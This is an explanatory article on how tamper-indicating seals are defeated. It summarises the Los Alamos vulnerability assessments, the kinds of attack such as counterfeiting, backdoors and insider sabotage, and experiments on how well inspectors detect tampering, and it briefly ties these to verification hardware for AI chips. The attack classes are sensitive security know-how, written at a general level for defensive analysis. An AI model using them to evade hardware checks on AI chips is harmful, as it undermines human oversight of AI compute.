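# How tamper-indicating seals and tamper-evident hardware are defeated, and what that means for governing AI chips

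## What a seal does and what it means to defeat one

A tamper-indicating seal is a device or material that leaves evidence when someone opens what it closes. Examples include the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle and the numbered strap on the door of a shipping container, neither of which keeps anyone out. People have relied on seals for at least 7,000 years, at first by pressing carved stamps into the clay stoppers of jars. They now use them on freight, ballots, forensic evidence, utility meters and stores of nuclear material. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, guessed that people in the United States install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day, or more than 200 million counting tamper-evident packaging. Some proposals for checking how companies and governments use AI chips similarly rely on hardware that shows afterwards whether anyone interfered with it.

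Roger Johnston, a physicist, ran the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A vulnerability assessment is an attempt to find and demonstrate ways to defeat a security device, and usually to suggest countermeasures. The team took some care over its terms because, as Johnston and Garcia (2002) complained in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the field had little formal theory and few meaningful standards, and even security professionals mixed up locks, seals and tags.

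### Locks, alarms, seals and tags

A lock delays or discourages entry. An alarm reports entry immediately, which helps only if guards can arrive in time. A seal just records entry, and someone has to inspect the seal later to find out. A tag identifies a particular object, as a licence plate identifies a car. A tag used for security should be hard to copy and hard to "lift", which means to move to another object without anyone noticing.

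Some products combine these functions. A barrier seal is both a lock and a seal, and *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) calls it a compromise, neither the best lock nor the best seal for a given job. Bar codes and radio-frequency tags only appear to combine functions. Warehouses use them to track stock, where the concern is honest error, and Johnston warns that they are rarely much use against tampering because people can easily counterfeit them or remove and reapply them.

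Every seal needs a unique identifier and an inspection to reveal tampering, according to Johnston and Warner in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*. The oldest method Johnston describes shows why the identifier matters. People probably once swept the ground in front of a dwelling before they left and looked for footprints when they came back. An intruder with a branch could sweep the ground again. A pattern stamped into wet clay is harder to restore because the intruder does not have the stamp. A modern cargo seal uses a serial number for the same purpose. Without one, a thief could cut the strap, take the goods and fit an identical strap. A working seal therefore includes a kind of tag, and a security tag must in turn show signs of tampering, or someone will remove it undetected.

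An alarm alerts a guard when it is triggered, whereas a seal has to be checked by an inspector or an automatic reader. The inspector also needs something to compare the seal with, even if that is only the number recorded when the seal was fitted. A seal that nobody checks may still deter a nervous thief, but it provides no information about tampering.

### The main families

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, classified the 94 products they had studied. Adhesive tapes were the largest group, with 28 designs, followed by metal cables with 18. Three designs were electronic, and the other 91 were passive, meaning that they need no electrical power.

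- Adhesive labels and tapes stick across an opening. The maker chooses a paper or film that tears or deforms for good when someone peels it.
- Wire and cable loops pass through a hasp, and a crimp or a one-way mechanism traps the ends. They descend from the lead seals of late antiquity, and users range from electricity companies to nuclear inspectors. Plastic straps and metal ribbons work in much the same way, with one end locking into the other.
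- Bolt seals put a metal pin through the hasp. Many are barrier seals, which can withstand hundreds or thousands of pounds of force.
- Passive fibre-optic seals use a loop made of a bundle of fibres. The inspector photographs the end of the bundle at fitting and again later, and a cut or a substitution changes the picture.
- Electronic seals run on a battery and keep monitoring. A common kind sends pulses of light round a fibre loop at intervals and registers a break when a pulse fails to return.
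- Sealed containers make the whole enclosure do the job, so that opening the box at any point should leave a mark on it.

No family of seals is best for every application. The right choice depends on the details of the application, including the adversary, the container, the staff and their training, and what happens if the seal fails (Johnston 2006, *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*).

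### What counts as a defeat

Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Johnston and Garcia's 1996 paper adds that the intruder must leave no evidence that can be found "by the inspection protocol used for that seal". Whether an attack defeats a seal therefore depends on how the seal is inspected. The same repaired label might get past a guard with a torch but fail under a microscope.

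Tearing a seal off therefore doesn't normally defeat it, because the next inspector will find it broken or missing, as intended. Vandals can tear off a seal in seconds. The Los Alamos team's claim was about the harder task of defeating a seal without being detected, which it managed in under a minute for the typical design.

The word "normally" covers two assumptions. The first is that the inspector knows there should be a seal. Shoppers, who are the inspectors of consumer goods, often don't know this. Johnston notes that the only mention of the seal is quite often on the seal itself, so removing it cleanly leaves no sign that it existed. An intruder can then defeat the seal just by removing it. The second assumption is that someone acts on what the inspector finds. Freight gets knocked about in transit, so an intruder can hope that a torn seal will pass for accidental damage.

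Since the answer depends on how hard the inspector looks, the Los Alamos team graded its defeats by the inspection they would survive:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
- Type 2 fools one who examines the outside of the seal with unusual care.
- Type 3 fools one who opens the seal and examines it by eye inside and out.
- Type 4 fools one who applies state-of-the-art forensic techniques.

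Johnston and Garcia classify about 15% of the 289 defeats they demonstrated, on 198 seal designs, as type 4, meaning that the team could not think of a technology that would catch the attack. They concede that the label is awkward, because nobody can prove that no technology would. Detection also depends partly on chance, so an inspector will sometimes miss a crude attack or spot a subtle one. Anyone who reads that a seal "was defeated" should ask which type of defeat it was, because better inspection of the same seal may be enough to fix a type 1 defeat, but there is no obvious fix for the inspector to try against type 4.

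### The use protocol

Inspection is one part of what the Los Alamos team calls the use protocol, which is everything people do with a seal over its life: buying, shipping, storing, fitting, inspecting, removing and disposing of it, as well as handling the data and training the staff. Johnston also includes unofficial procedures and the response to signs of tampering. The team's rule was that a seal is no better than its use protocol.

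Someone who attacks a seal mostly has to fool a person, and the opportunities run from storage to disposal. Anyone who gets at the seals in the storeroom can plant a flaw in them before use. An insider can fit an intact seal to a door that is not shut. Discarded seals supply parts for counterfeits. According to Johnston, most inspectors have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and some sign the form without looking. None of this has much to do with how well the seal was made, which is why he thinks a modest seal used carefully can outperform a sophisticated one used badly.

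This also complicates testing. Johnston and Garcia often found that the client had never properly defined the use protocol or did not follow it consistently, so it was unclear what an attack would have to get past. Anyone who bench-tests the hardware alone has to assume how it would be inspected, and the result is only as realistic as that assumption.

### False accepts and false rejects

An inspector can mistakenly pass a seal that someone attacked (a false accept) or flag one that nobody tampered with (a false reject). Real seals pick up scratches, dirt and weather damage, so the inspector has to decide how much irregularity to tolerate. Tolerating more reduces false rejects but increases false accepts.

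Johnston and Garcia consider false rejects about as undesirable as false accepts for most applications, because accusing someone of tampering has serious repercussions. They make exceptions for goods cheap enough to throw away on suspicion and for cases where a laboratory can reliably determine afterwards whether tampering occurred.

When tampering is rare, false rejects can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that inspectors check 10,000 seals, five of which intruders have attacked. The inspectors catch four of the five and wrongly reject 1% of the rest. They will then reject about 104 seals, only four of them correctly. An office that has to investigate all 104 will soon be under pressure to relax its threshold so that it rejects fewer seals, and it will then miss some of the four attacks it would have caught.

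The 1% is not a measured rate for seals, but nuclear inspection uses a similar figure. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests statistically whether nuclear material is missing from a site's accounts, it generally sets the false alarm probability to a small value such as 1% to limit how many discrepancies it must investigate. Nuclear material accountants can choose that figure in advance because they have a statistical model of measurement error. An inspector judging whether a scuffed label shows tampering can't set a false alarm rate this way.

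Intruders can set off false alarms on purpose to weaken the response to a real one. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who shake a bank's windows night after night, then break in once the police respond slowly or not at all, or the bank has switched the alarm off.

### Resistant, evident and responding hardware

Three easily confused terms recur in writing about protected hardware. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to get into, for example because it has a thick steel case. Tamper-evident hardware may be easy to get into, but interference leaves traces that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responding hardware detects interference as it happens and acts at once, usually by erasing secret keys.

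Seals are tamper-evident devices, and Johnston objects to the other labels vendors give them. "Tamper-resistant" describes locks, and he considers "tamper-proof" worse because it implies an invincibility that nobody could prove, and because a seal that no one could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering.

Tamper-evident hardware depends on a competent inspector examining it later. Tamper-responding hardware can protect its secret without an inspector, but its sensors must be working at the moment of the attack. Its false alarms are also harder to reverse, because a device that erases its key has lost it, while an inspector who wrongly suspects a seal can look again. One product can do both jobs. "Anti-evidence" seals, for example, erase a stored secret when opened, so a later inspector learns of the tampering from the secret's absence.

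### Why anyone settles for evidence

Tampering often can't be prevented. A lock only delays a determined intruder, and an alarm needs guards who can respond, which is difficult to arrange for a container at sea. Johnston and Warner argue that if you cannot respond immediately, you do not need a real-time alarm. Seals are useful in such cases, and they are also light and cheap, mostly need no power, and come off quickly in an emergency. When American railways adopted disposable numbered seals in the late nineteenth century, workers no longer had to take inventory of a boxcar that arrived with its seal intact.

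Computer scientists faced the same choice. *Security Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) describes a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers. The tutorial set out eight design principles, plus two from physical security that Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One of those two was compromise recording, the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace more elaborate measures to prevent one. Their example was a very strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily reach the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. If the papers contain a battle plan, its owners can then draw up a different one.

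Evidence of tampering is worth having when someone can still act on it, such as by changing a plan or throwing away tampered aspirin, or when it deters intruders who fear being caught. It is worth far less if the harm is done before anyone looks and the intruder does not fear discovery.

Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that a computer could keep a reliable record of a break-in. Breaking into a computer usually damages nothing physical, and a clever intruder can undo the changes, including any note the machine kept of the intrusion. A system too weak to keep the intruder out may also be too weak to protect its own log. Logging has since become common anyway, and Smith calls event logging and auditing an essential feature of every secure system, although the textbook that Saltzer wrote with Kaashoek in 2009 still leaves compromise recording off its list of principles. The popularity of logs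 shows that people find an imperfect record better than none, but it doesn't resolve Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt.

Physical seals can lose the evidence of entry too, though they look safer because torn foil does not mend itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* defines a seal as a device designed to leave "non-erasable, unambiguous evidence", but making the evidence non-erasable is the difficult part. Johnston concluded that the weak point of existing seals is preserving the evidence until the inspection, more than detecting entry. The intruder can hide or erase the evidence, or replace the whole seal with a counterfeit that has none. It helps to keep part of the record elsewhere, as when an inspector takes home a photograph of a seal's fibre bundle. The intruder then has to reproduce the original pattern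 well enough to match a picture he cannot alter, though he may still succeed if the inspector does not compare the two carefully.

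## Laboratory attacks on 244 seals

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent about fifteen years measuring how hard seals are to defeat. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail and developed 393 attacks on them, and it claimed to have defeated every design. The claim needs checking, because very few of the attacks went through a blind test.

### How the series grew

Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995), in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, examined 79 non-electronic designs and learned to defeat all of them with quick, low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia (1996) extended the work to 94 designs and 132 defeats. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, raised the count to 198 designs and 289 defeats, and again reported quickly defeating all of them with methods available to almost anyone. Johnston (2006), in *New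 Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave the figures for 244 designs and added that the team had looked at about 200 more in less detail, with similar results.

Johnston later moved to Argonne National Laboratory. Its 2008 web page *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* repeats the 244-seal figures without adding to them. Argonne's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) claims assessments of well over 1,000 devices, systems and programmes, but that count includes locks, voting machines and medical devices, so it can't be used as a larger version of the seal survey.

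### The rules of the tests

Each timing is for one well-practised person working alone with only low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia defined low-tech attacks as those using fairly cheap tools and supplies that the public can readily buy. They also allowed the use of a home or commercial machine shop, and any help the seal's manufacturer or user would give to anyone who asked. Some defeats took the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. One person could carry everything needed for any of the 132 defeats in the 1996 paper, and some toolkits fitted in a trouser pocket.

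*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) states in a presenter's note that the attack times include only the time spent at the container, not practice or any work done elsewhere beforehand. This is the right measure for a guard who wants to know how long an intruder must go unobserved, but it understates the total effort.

To count as a defeat, an attack had to reliably escape detection under the inspection procedure actually used for that application. If the team had no particular user in mind, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure. If there was none, the team devised one it considered typical for that type of seal.

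The team included an artist, a former car-body repairman, an industrial psychologist, physicists, technicians and students. Johnston writes that they began by asking junior staff how people really used the seal, because managers and vendors often had an unrealistic picture. Next they handled the seal and brainstormed attacks without criticising any idea, then ranked the ideas and developed the promising ones. They tried simple attacks first because those usually worked. Johnston's remark that the team had "not yet seen a seal that requires high-tech attacks" therefore means that simple methods were enough. It does not show what a well-equipped laboratory could do to the same seals.

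### The results

For each of the 244 designs, the 2006 summary takes the fastest attack the team found and reports the following figures.

| Fastest attack on each of 244 designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

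The means are well above the medians because a minority of designs took much more time or money to defeat. Even so, one person could defeat most of the designs within about two minutes and all of them within about half an hour. Johnston considered the time to devise an attack the most informative of these numbers because it suggests that the attacks were fairly obvious. He added that becoming proficient at them often took much longer.

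In 1996 Johnston and Garcia reported a mean defeat time of 4.3 minutes. That mean covers all 132 defeats, including slower second and third ways to attack the same seal, while the 2006 mean of 1.4 minutes counts only the fastest attack on each design. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the team became faster or the seals worse. If the team had three ways to defeat a seal, taking 30 seconds, 5 minutes and 12 minutes, a mean of the 1996 kind would include all three times, which average nearly 6 minutes, and a mean of the 2006 kind would include only the 30 seconds. An intruder needs just one method, so the fastest attack is the better guide to how long a seal holds out.

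*Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) allows a fair comparison with 1996. It averages over all 289 attacks on 198 designs and reports a mean of 3.9 minutes, so the typical attack time had hardly changed while the number of designs doubled. The median was 1.4 minutes, which is also the 2006 mean, so the two datasets are easy to confuse. Attacks took from three seconds to two hours, and the tools cost from 2 cents to $3,000. One attack took five seconds to think of and another took ten days.

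### Price and technology

A seal's price was a poor guide to how long it took to defeat, even though the most expensive seals in the study cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The linear correlation between unit price and defeat time was 0.10, which means price accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat times. On average, a seal took 0.3 seconds longer to defeat for each extra dollar it cost. The 1996 correlation was 0.08, and among seals that cost less than a dollar, the more expensive ones took no longer to defeat on average.

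These correlations are fairly crude. Johnston plotted prices and times on logarithmic scales, but the published slope is for a straight line fitted to ordinary dollars and seconds. A few very expensive seals can largely determine such a line, and a correlation of ranks or logarithms might be higher or lower. The fit also uses all 393 attacks, so a design with several attacks counts several times. The data support the claim that paying more doesn't reliably buy a seal that is slower to defeat, but they don't show that two particular seals with different prices will perform alike.

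Defeat time was also only weakly correlated (0.19) with the seal's level of technology. Johnston and his colleagues offer several reasons. An electronic seal still has to attach to a physical door and still depends on the people who fit and read it. It has more parts to attack, and its users are less likely to understand how it works. Johnston also found that inspectors trusted the electronic reader too much and would accept a seal it had passed despite obvious physical signs of tampering.

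Still, the evidence on electronic seals is thin. Johnston and colleagues counted only six electrically powered seals in the set of 198, and had tentative attacks on four more that they had not yet demonstrated. The finding that high technology did not help rests mostly on comparisons among mechanical and adhesive seals, plus a few electronic products from the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Kinds of attack

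The team counted at least 105 ways to attack seals and sorted most of them into ten classes. In a pick attack, the intruder opens the original seal without damaging it, whereas an unsealing attack does some damage that the intruder then repairs or hides. Most of the 132 defeats in the 1996 set involved opening and reclosing the seal and repairing any damage, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997).

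The intruder can also replace the original seal. The team uses "counterfeiting" for copies made outside the factory and "replicating" for duplicates that come from the factory itself, for example through bribery or a break-in. Counterfeits can be cruder than manufacturers tend to assume, because an inspector normally sees only the outside of a seal. The copy has to look the same and perhaps seem to function, but it need not work the same way inside.

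Two classes of attack take place before the seal is protecting anything. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a defect in the seal, which can happen as early as design or manufacture. In the other class, someone sabotages the sealing process, for example through an insider. An inspector who later looks for damage may find none, because the intruder did not need to force anything.

Three more classes target information and electronics: altering the serial number or the inspection reports, interfering with the device that reads the seal, and attacking an electronic seal's sensors, processor, power supply or stored data. The tenth class, the failure-mode attack, exploits mistakes by the security staff, which the intruder either waits for or provokes.

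Johnston concludes that the attacker, not the defender, defines the problem. A manufacturer may add excellent features against counterfeiting, but an intruder who can open the original seal without leaving evidence has no reason to counterfeit it. A seal can therefore do well in a laboratory test of one feature and still be easy to defeat in another way.

### Countermeasures and grades of defeat

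The team thought most of its attacks could be countered. By Johnston's count, 60% of the 393 attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more costly. That leaves about 13%, or roughly 50 attacks, without a practical remedy. Some countermeasures were small changes to the seal, but more often they changed how people install and inspect it. For example, an inspector who has handled samples of attacked seals and knows the most likely attacks can look for the traces those attacks leave.

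These shares count attacks rather than seals, so the figure of 60% doesn't mean that cheap measures would secure 60% of the designs. A seal may have one attack with a cheap fix and another without, and an intruder will use the second. The team rarely got the chance to test its countermeasures rigorously, so the shares are largely expert judgement. A change can introduce a new weakness, so Johnston and Garcia recommend a fresh assessment after any change, though they say clients rarely order one.

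Clients often failed to adopt the fixes. Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who were distressed to see their seal defeated, relaxed when they heard that a simple countermeasure existed, and then never implemented it. The 2002 survey also found that users almost never make the simple changes that could greatly improve a seal.

The team put roughly 15% of the defeats in the 2002 set, about 43 of 289, in type 4, its highest grade. That percentage does not apply to the later 393 defeats. Better inspection offers no obvious answer to type 4 attacks, but other defences might still work. For instance, if an attack depends on access to spare seals and cannot be detected even with a microscope, locking the storeroom could still prevent it.

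### How well the team tested its attacks

Johnston's 2006 summary is unusually open about how the team decided that an attack had worked. The counts below are approximate numbers of attacks calculated from its percentages, and they do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| How the team confirmed the attack | Share of 393 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with actual users or inspectors | 7% | 28 |
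| Less formal tests in which users or inspectors examined attacked seals and missed the attack | 7% | 28 |
| A demonstration, after which users or inspectors called the attack viable | 22% | 86 |
| A briefing that convinced the users | 30% | 118 |
| The team's own judgement, with no user or application to test against | 34% | 134 |

In a blind test, the inspectors don't know which seals someone has attacked, and in a double-blind test, the people running the session don't know either. Only about 55 of the 393 attacks, those in the first two rows of the table, got past someone who was examining attacked seals. For about half, the evidence is that users agreed the attack would work. For the remaining third, readers have to rely on the team's experience.

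The team's timings are good evidence that a practised person can open and restore the seal within the stated time, because the team could observe this directly at the bench. The claim that the inspector will miss the attack is central to the definition of a defeat, but it has the least direct evidence. This claim is about people, and only the first two rows test it.

Users' opinions are some evidence that an attack works, because few security managers want to hear that their seal is easy to defeat. Johnston reports that many responded with vehement denial, so a manager who concedes the point after a demonstration does so reluctantly. But a manager's agreement that an attack is viable doesn't establish how often inspectors would miss it, which could be one time in three or nearly every time.

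Blind tests were scarce in large part because sponsors rarely wanted to pay for the last four steps of the team's 12-step procedure, which are to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously and test the countermeasures rigorously. These steps are slow, expensive and hard to make realistic. They also make security managers uncomfortable, because they show vividly that the weaknesses exist. Most sponsors were content to hear about an attack, watch it or examine some attacked seals.

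Johnston also argues that very realistic tests are probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap. This is reasonable when the intruder leaves behind a genuine seal from the same factory, since an inspector would have little to notice. His argument is weaker for a repaired label, because detection depends on the quality of the repair and how closely the inspector looks.

Even in the blind tests, attacks should have been easier to catch than in the field, because managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew they were in an experiment, were on high alert and did not always follow their usual routine. Normal wear can also hide a real intruder's imperfect repair. Johnston and colleagues estimated that about 2% of inspected seals typically look questionable, because of manufacturing defects, fitting errors, ageing, accidental damage, tampering or other causes.

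The laboratory conditions also favoured the attacker, who had practised on the design, worked undisturbed and did not risk arrest. A seal in use may also be inside a building with fences, guards and alarms, and Johnston and Garcia admit that the interaction between such layers is extremely hard to analyse. The Los Alamos researchers said in 1997 that defeating a seal doesn't automatically mean the overall security programme has failed.

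### What a vulnerability assessment can establish

A vulnerability assessment ends when time or money runs out, and the assessors cannot know whether they have found the best attack. Johnston and Garcia say that a thorough assessment needs dozens or even hundreds of samples, yet clients often gave them only one seal and wanted it back undamaged. A real adversary may have fewer constraints, especially since most manufacturers give away free samples. An intruder may therefore be able to defeat any of the 244 designs faster than the published times.

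The method also cannot show that a seal is secure. Johnston and Garcia hold that every security device has multiple vulnerabilities and that an assessment which finds none has "zero value". This is sensible advice for a manager who might otherwise treat an assessment as proof of security. But if assessors think they have failed when they find no weakness, a success rate of 100% is less surprising. The small amount of time and money the attacks took is more informative than the success rate.

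The median of 12 minutes to devise an attack covers only ideas that eventually worked, and the 2006 summary doesn't count the ones that failed. It also omits off-site preparation time and any inside information the attackers used, both of which Johnston and Garcia had earlier said a proper assessment should report. The fuller reports to sponsors may have contained these details, but outsiders can't check.

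Government agencies and private companies funded the work, and the 244 designs were not a random sample. They made up fewer than 5% of the more than 5,000 types of seal that Johnston estimated existed. Only with a random sample would defeating all 244 imply, with 95% confidence, that this team could have defeated at least 98.8% of all designs. The selection probably did not favour weak products, since users relied on about half of the designs for critical applications, including 46 for nuclear safeguards.

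Outsiders also cannot repeat the specific attacks, because the team did not publicly identify weak products or publish its methods. It did offer to discuss them with people who had a legitimate interest. Withholding the methods is easy to defend, since publishing them would have helped thieves and smugglers, but it means that the public evidence consists of summary statistics from a single group, most of whose papers share the same lead author.

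Those summaries differ slightly. Johnston's 2006 newsletter article mentions up to eight successful attacks on one seal, a median cost of 9 cents for each further attack and harder countermeasures for 27% of attacks. His *American Scientist* article of the same year gives six attacks, 5 cents and 30%. An official abstract of the 2002 survey counts its 198 seals in addition to the earlier ones, while the team's own papers give 198 as the total. These differences don't change the main result, but they are a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

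### Tests by other people

In 1993, before the Los Alamos series began to appear, Sandia National Laboratories tested seals for US Department of Energy sites that stored nuclear material. *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report* (Horton and Waddoups, 1993) focuses mainly on durability. Horton and Waddoups peeled adhesive seals off test plates, soaked them in solvents, shook them, dropped them and scraped them with sandpaper. They also ranked the seals for tamper resistance but published only the ranks, because they considered the vulnerability results too sensitive.

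They tested paper, vinyl and polyester-film adhesive seals and found none of the three types defeatable under a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present whenever the vault is open and to watch each other. This result and the Los Alamos results can both be true. The Los Alamos attacker worked alone, so the Los Alamos times show how long an intruder needs without a witness, and the two-person rule is meant to prevent him from having that time. A seal that takes less than a minute to defeat in private may still be quite safe under that rule.

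In Sandia's rankings, as in the Los Alamos results, more expensive seals were not consistently better. Of the three types of adhesive seal, vinyl ranked first for tamper resistance at 25 cents to $1.25, paper second at 19 cents, and polyester last, although it cost the most at 78 cents to $2.70. Among four kinds of loop seal, a cable type that cost 59 cents ranked above a padlock type that cost $3.11. Sandia's rankings cover only a handful of products, but they support the Los Alamos finding with results from a second laboratory.

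Horton and Waddoups also found that more durable seals showed tampering less clearly. Paper and vinyl seals were fragile, so they showed tampering well but were more easily damaged in handling. Polyester seals survived handling well, but their toughness made tampering less obvious. The overall score gave tamper resistance the same weight as each of seven durability measures, and polyester won easily. Horton and Waddoups recommended a polyester seal for its durability, although it ranked last for tamper resistance.

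A second Sandia volume compared more loop, fibre-optic and adhesive seals for durability and tamper resistance. Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined commercially available seals against agreed requirements for a store of fissile material at Mayak in Russia. These studies help a buyer choose among products, but they do not independently repeat the Los Alamos timings.

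Hobbyists have come closer to repeating the attacks. In 2010 DEF CON, a hacker conference, held its first tamper-evidence contest and gave contestants a box closed with a variety of seals. *Tamper Evident Seals* (2011), the summary of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that contestants, including people with little experience and few tools, defeated every device. This supports the claim that the attacks don't require a national laboratory.

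Teams in the 2013 contest had less than ten hours to defeat the seals, replace the object inside and present their work to judges, according to the call for entries, *Tamper Evident Contest*. The contest therefore provides no equivalent of the 43-second median. Hackaday's *DEF CON* (2013) describes an area at the same conference where volunteers handed out tools and taught people how to bypass seals, so the teams could draw on methods that others had already worked out.

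The three judges graded each defeat on an adaptation of the Los Alamos scale, which the organiser set out in a forum post (stits, in *Defcon 21 Tamper Evident Contest Results*). A seal scored 1 if it looked intact at arm's length, 2 if it passed close inspection, 3 if the judges still found nothing after peeling it back or opening it, and 4 if only photographs could convince them that it had been tampered with. The judges knew that the teams had attacked every seal, so they were more suspicious than a guard making routine checks.

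Thibodeau's news article *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices* reports similar claims by two researchers. One of them, Michaud, said he had phoned a manufacturer to ask for a sample and received a stack of genuine seals, which supports Johnston's warning about free samples. But Michaud had worked with the Argonne team, so his account is not fully independent of it.

The Los Alamos figures are twenty years old and cover products from the 1990s and early 2000s. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a newer Sandia prototype whose materials "bruise" when someone interferes with it, which makes the damage hard to hide. This addresses Johnston's complaint that intruders can erase the evidence, but a prototype doesn't show how the seals now in use would perform. Testing guidance has changed more slowly. In 2023 the standards body ASTM reapproved its two-page *Standard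 Guide for Inspection and Evaluation of Tampering of Security Seals* (1994), which applies only to single-use locking devices.

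## Tests of inspectors and documented cases

The Los Alamos group tested few of its attacks on inspectors, but it ran two other experiments on how well people spot tampering. An Olympic doping scandal and a lawsuit over voting machines show how inspection can fail in practice.

### Can people spot tampering?

In 2006 the Los Alamos team gave a brief test to tamper-detection experts at the Security Seals Symposium in Santa Barbara, California. An undergraduate had quickly tampered with some food and drug packages using readily available tools, and the team asked the experts which packages she had attacked. The experts did no better than random guessing. Johnston reports 72 participants, while Johnston and Warner report 71.

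Neither account gives the number of packages, the share of correct answers or the balance between false accepts and false rejects. A result "statistically the same" as guessing means the experts showed no detectable skill, but a short test can miss modest skill. The number of packages matters as much as the number of experts, since a few good repairs could have misled every expert in the same way.

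The experts were also looking at consumer packaging, which Johnston considers poor. He says manufacturers often design it more to show due diligence and reduce jury awards than to reveal tampering. The experts may have failed because there was little to see, so the result can't be used as a detection rate for cargo or nuclear seals. It does suggest that general expertise is little help to someone who hasn't studied the particular product.

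In the team's other experiment, which used clay, Johnston and Martinez (2001, *Were ancient seals secure?*) demonstrated four ways to defeat seal impressions with materials available thousands of years ago. Counterfeiting was the easiest. In several trials, volunteers looked at a genuine impression and then tried to pick out the counterfeits among other impressions, sometimes with the genuine one still in front of them and sometimes from memory. They were wrong nearly a third of the time. Although the team had told them that only a small minority were counterfeit, they called far too many impressions fake.

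An error rate of nearly a third may be worse than it sounds. If 10% of the impressions were counterfeit, for example, a volunteer who called them all genuine without looking would have been wrong only 10% of the time. That volunteer would also have caught no counterfeits, so a single error rate is a poor measure of an inspector. Johnston's summary of the clay trials doesn't give separate rates for false accepts and false rejects, which are needed to judge how well the volunteers did.

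The volunteers were frustrated that nobody had told them what to look for. The counterfeits were consistently smaller than the genuine impressions, by an average of 7.5% or 9.5% depending on the casting material, because the casts used to make them shrank as they dried. Johnston notes that a difference of this size might go unnoticed without a side-by-side comparison.

### Why test inspectors are too suspicious

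Johnston and Garcia typically saw what they call "artificial paranoia" in experiments. People who know they are in a tampering test expect to find tampering, so they treat ordinary scratches and misprints as evidence of it. They also have little to lose by raising a false alarm. In normal work, inspectors rarely or never see an attacked seal, and a wrong accusation can have serious repercussions, so they assume the same scratch is harmless.

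This changes the inspector's error rates even if his eyesight and skill stay the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he scores every seal for irregularity. Untouched seals score 0 on average and attacked seals score 1, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a test, he rejects anything above 0.5, so he wrongly rejects 31% of untouched seals and accepts 31% of attacked ones. At work, he rejects only scores above 2. His false rejects fall to about 2%, but he now accepts 84% of attacked seals.

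A detection rate from a test therefore probably overstates how often inspectors would detect tampering in the field, especially if the false rejects aren't reported.

### Trusting the reader

Electronic readers tend to cause the opposite error by making inspectors too willing to accept a seal. Johnston (2006) warns in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that using a reader often lowers the chance of detecting tampering. A reader can check only what it was built to check, such as a stored number or an unbroken loop, so it won't detect pry marks on the casing or a hinge that someone has removed and replaced. An inspector who looked at the whole door might notice these signs, but may take the reader's signal to mean that everything is intact.

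Johnston also thinks seal readers distract inspectors and make them feel less personally involved in the examination. To avoid this, his team built a prototype truck seal whose reader speaks a slogan aloud, and the inspector has to recognise whether it is the right one. Johnston says people using it kept checking the container and its surroundings closely. He gives no figures for this or for how often a reader leads someone to overlook damage, so over-trust in readers is an experienced assessor's observation rather than a measured effect.

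Some inspectors sign the form without looking at the seal. The team's solution was to make them read the code from an anti-evidence seal and send it to headquarters, so that finding the right code amounts to checking the seal. This is a sensible use of electronics because it gives the inspector a reason to look at the seal, though it doesn't ensure that he looks at anything else.

### What helps an inspector

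The cheapest aid for inspectors is an unused seal of the same kind as the one they are checking, kept somewhere safe. Johnston recommends holding the two side by side and comparing their size, colour, gloss, lettering and digit spacing. If an inspector has no spare seal to compare, a counterfeit only has to match what the inspector remembers.

A photograph taken when a seal is fitted records how that particular seal looked, while a reference sample shows only how the product should look. Johnston recommends comparing the photograph with a later one in a blink comparator, which switches rapidly between two aligned images so that any difference appears to jump or flicker. The inspector then doesn't have to remember details from one picture while searching the other. Johnston calls the method very powerful for adhesive labels. Without it, or some other comparison of before-and-after photographs,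 his team thought such labels were useful only in undemanding cases, such as when the user is bluffing or the adversary is very lazy.

For adhesive labels, Johnston also suggests smelling for traces of solvent or glue, or using a chemical detector, which cost between $200 and $9,000 at the time. He thinks the best test is to watch closely how the label behaves as the inspector removes it. This destroys the seal, so the inspector has to fit and record a new one each time.

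Practice examining attacked seals should also help inspectors, but few users want to pay for the training, according to Johnston, and manufacturers fear that explaining the countermeasures would draw attention to their products' weaknesses.

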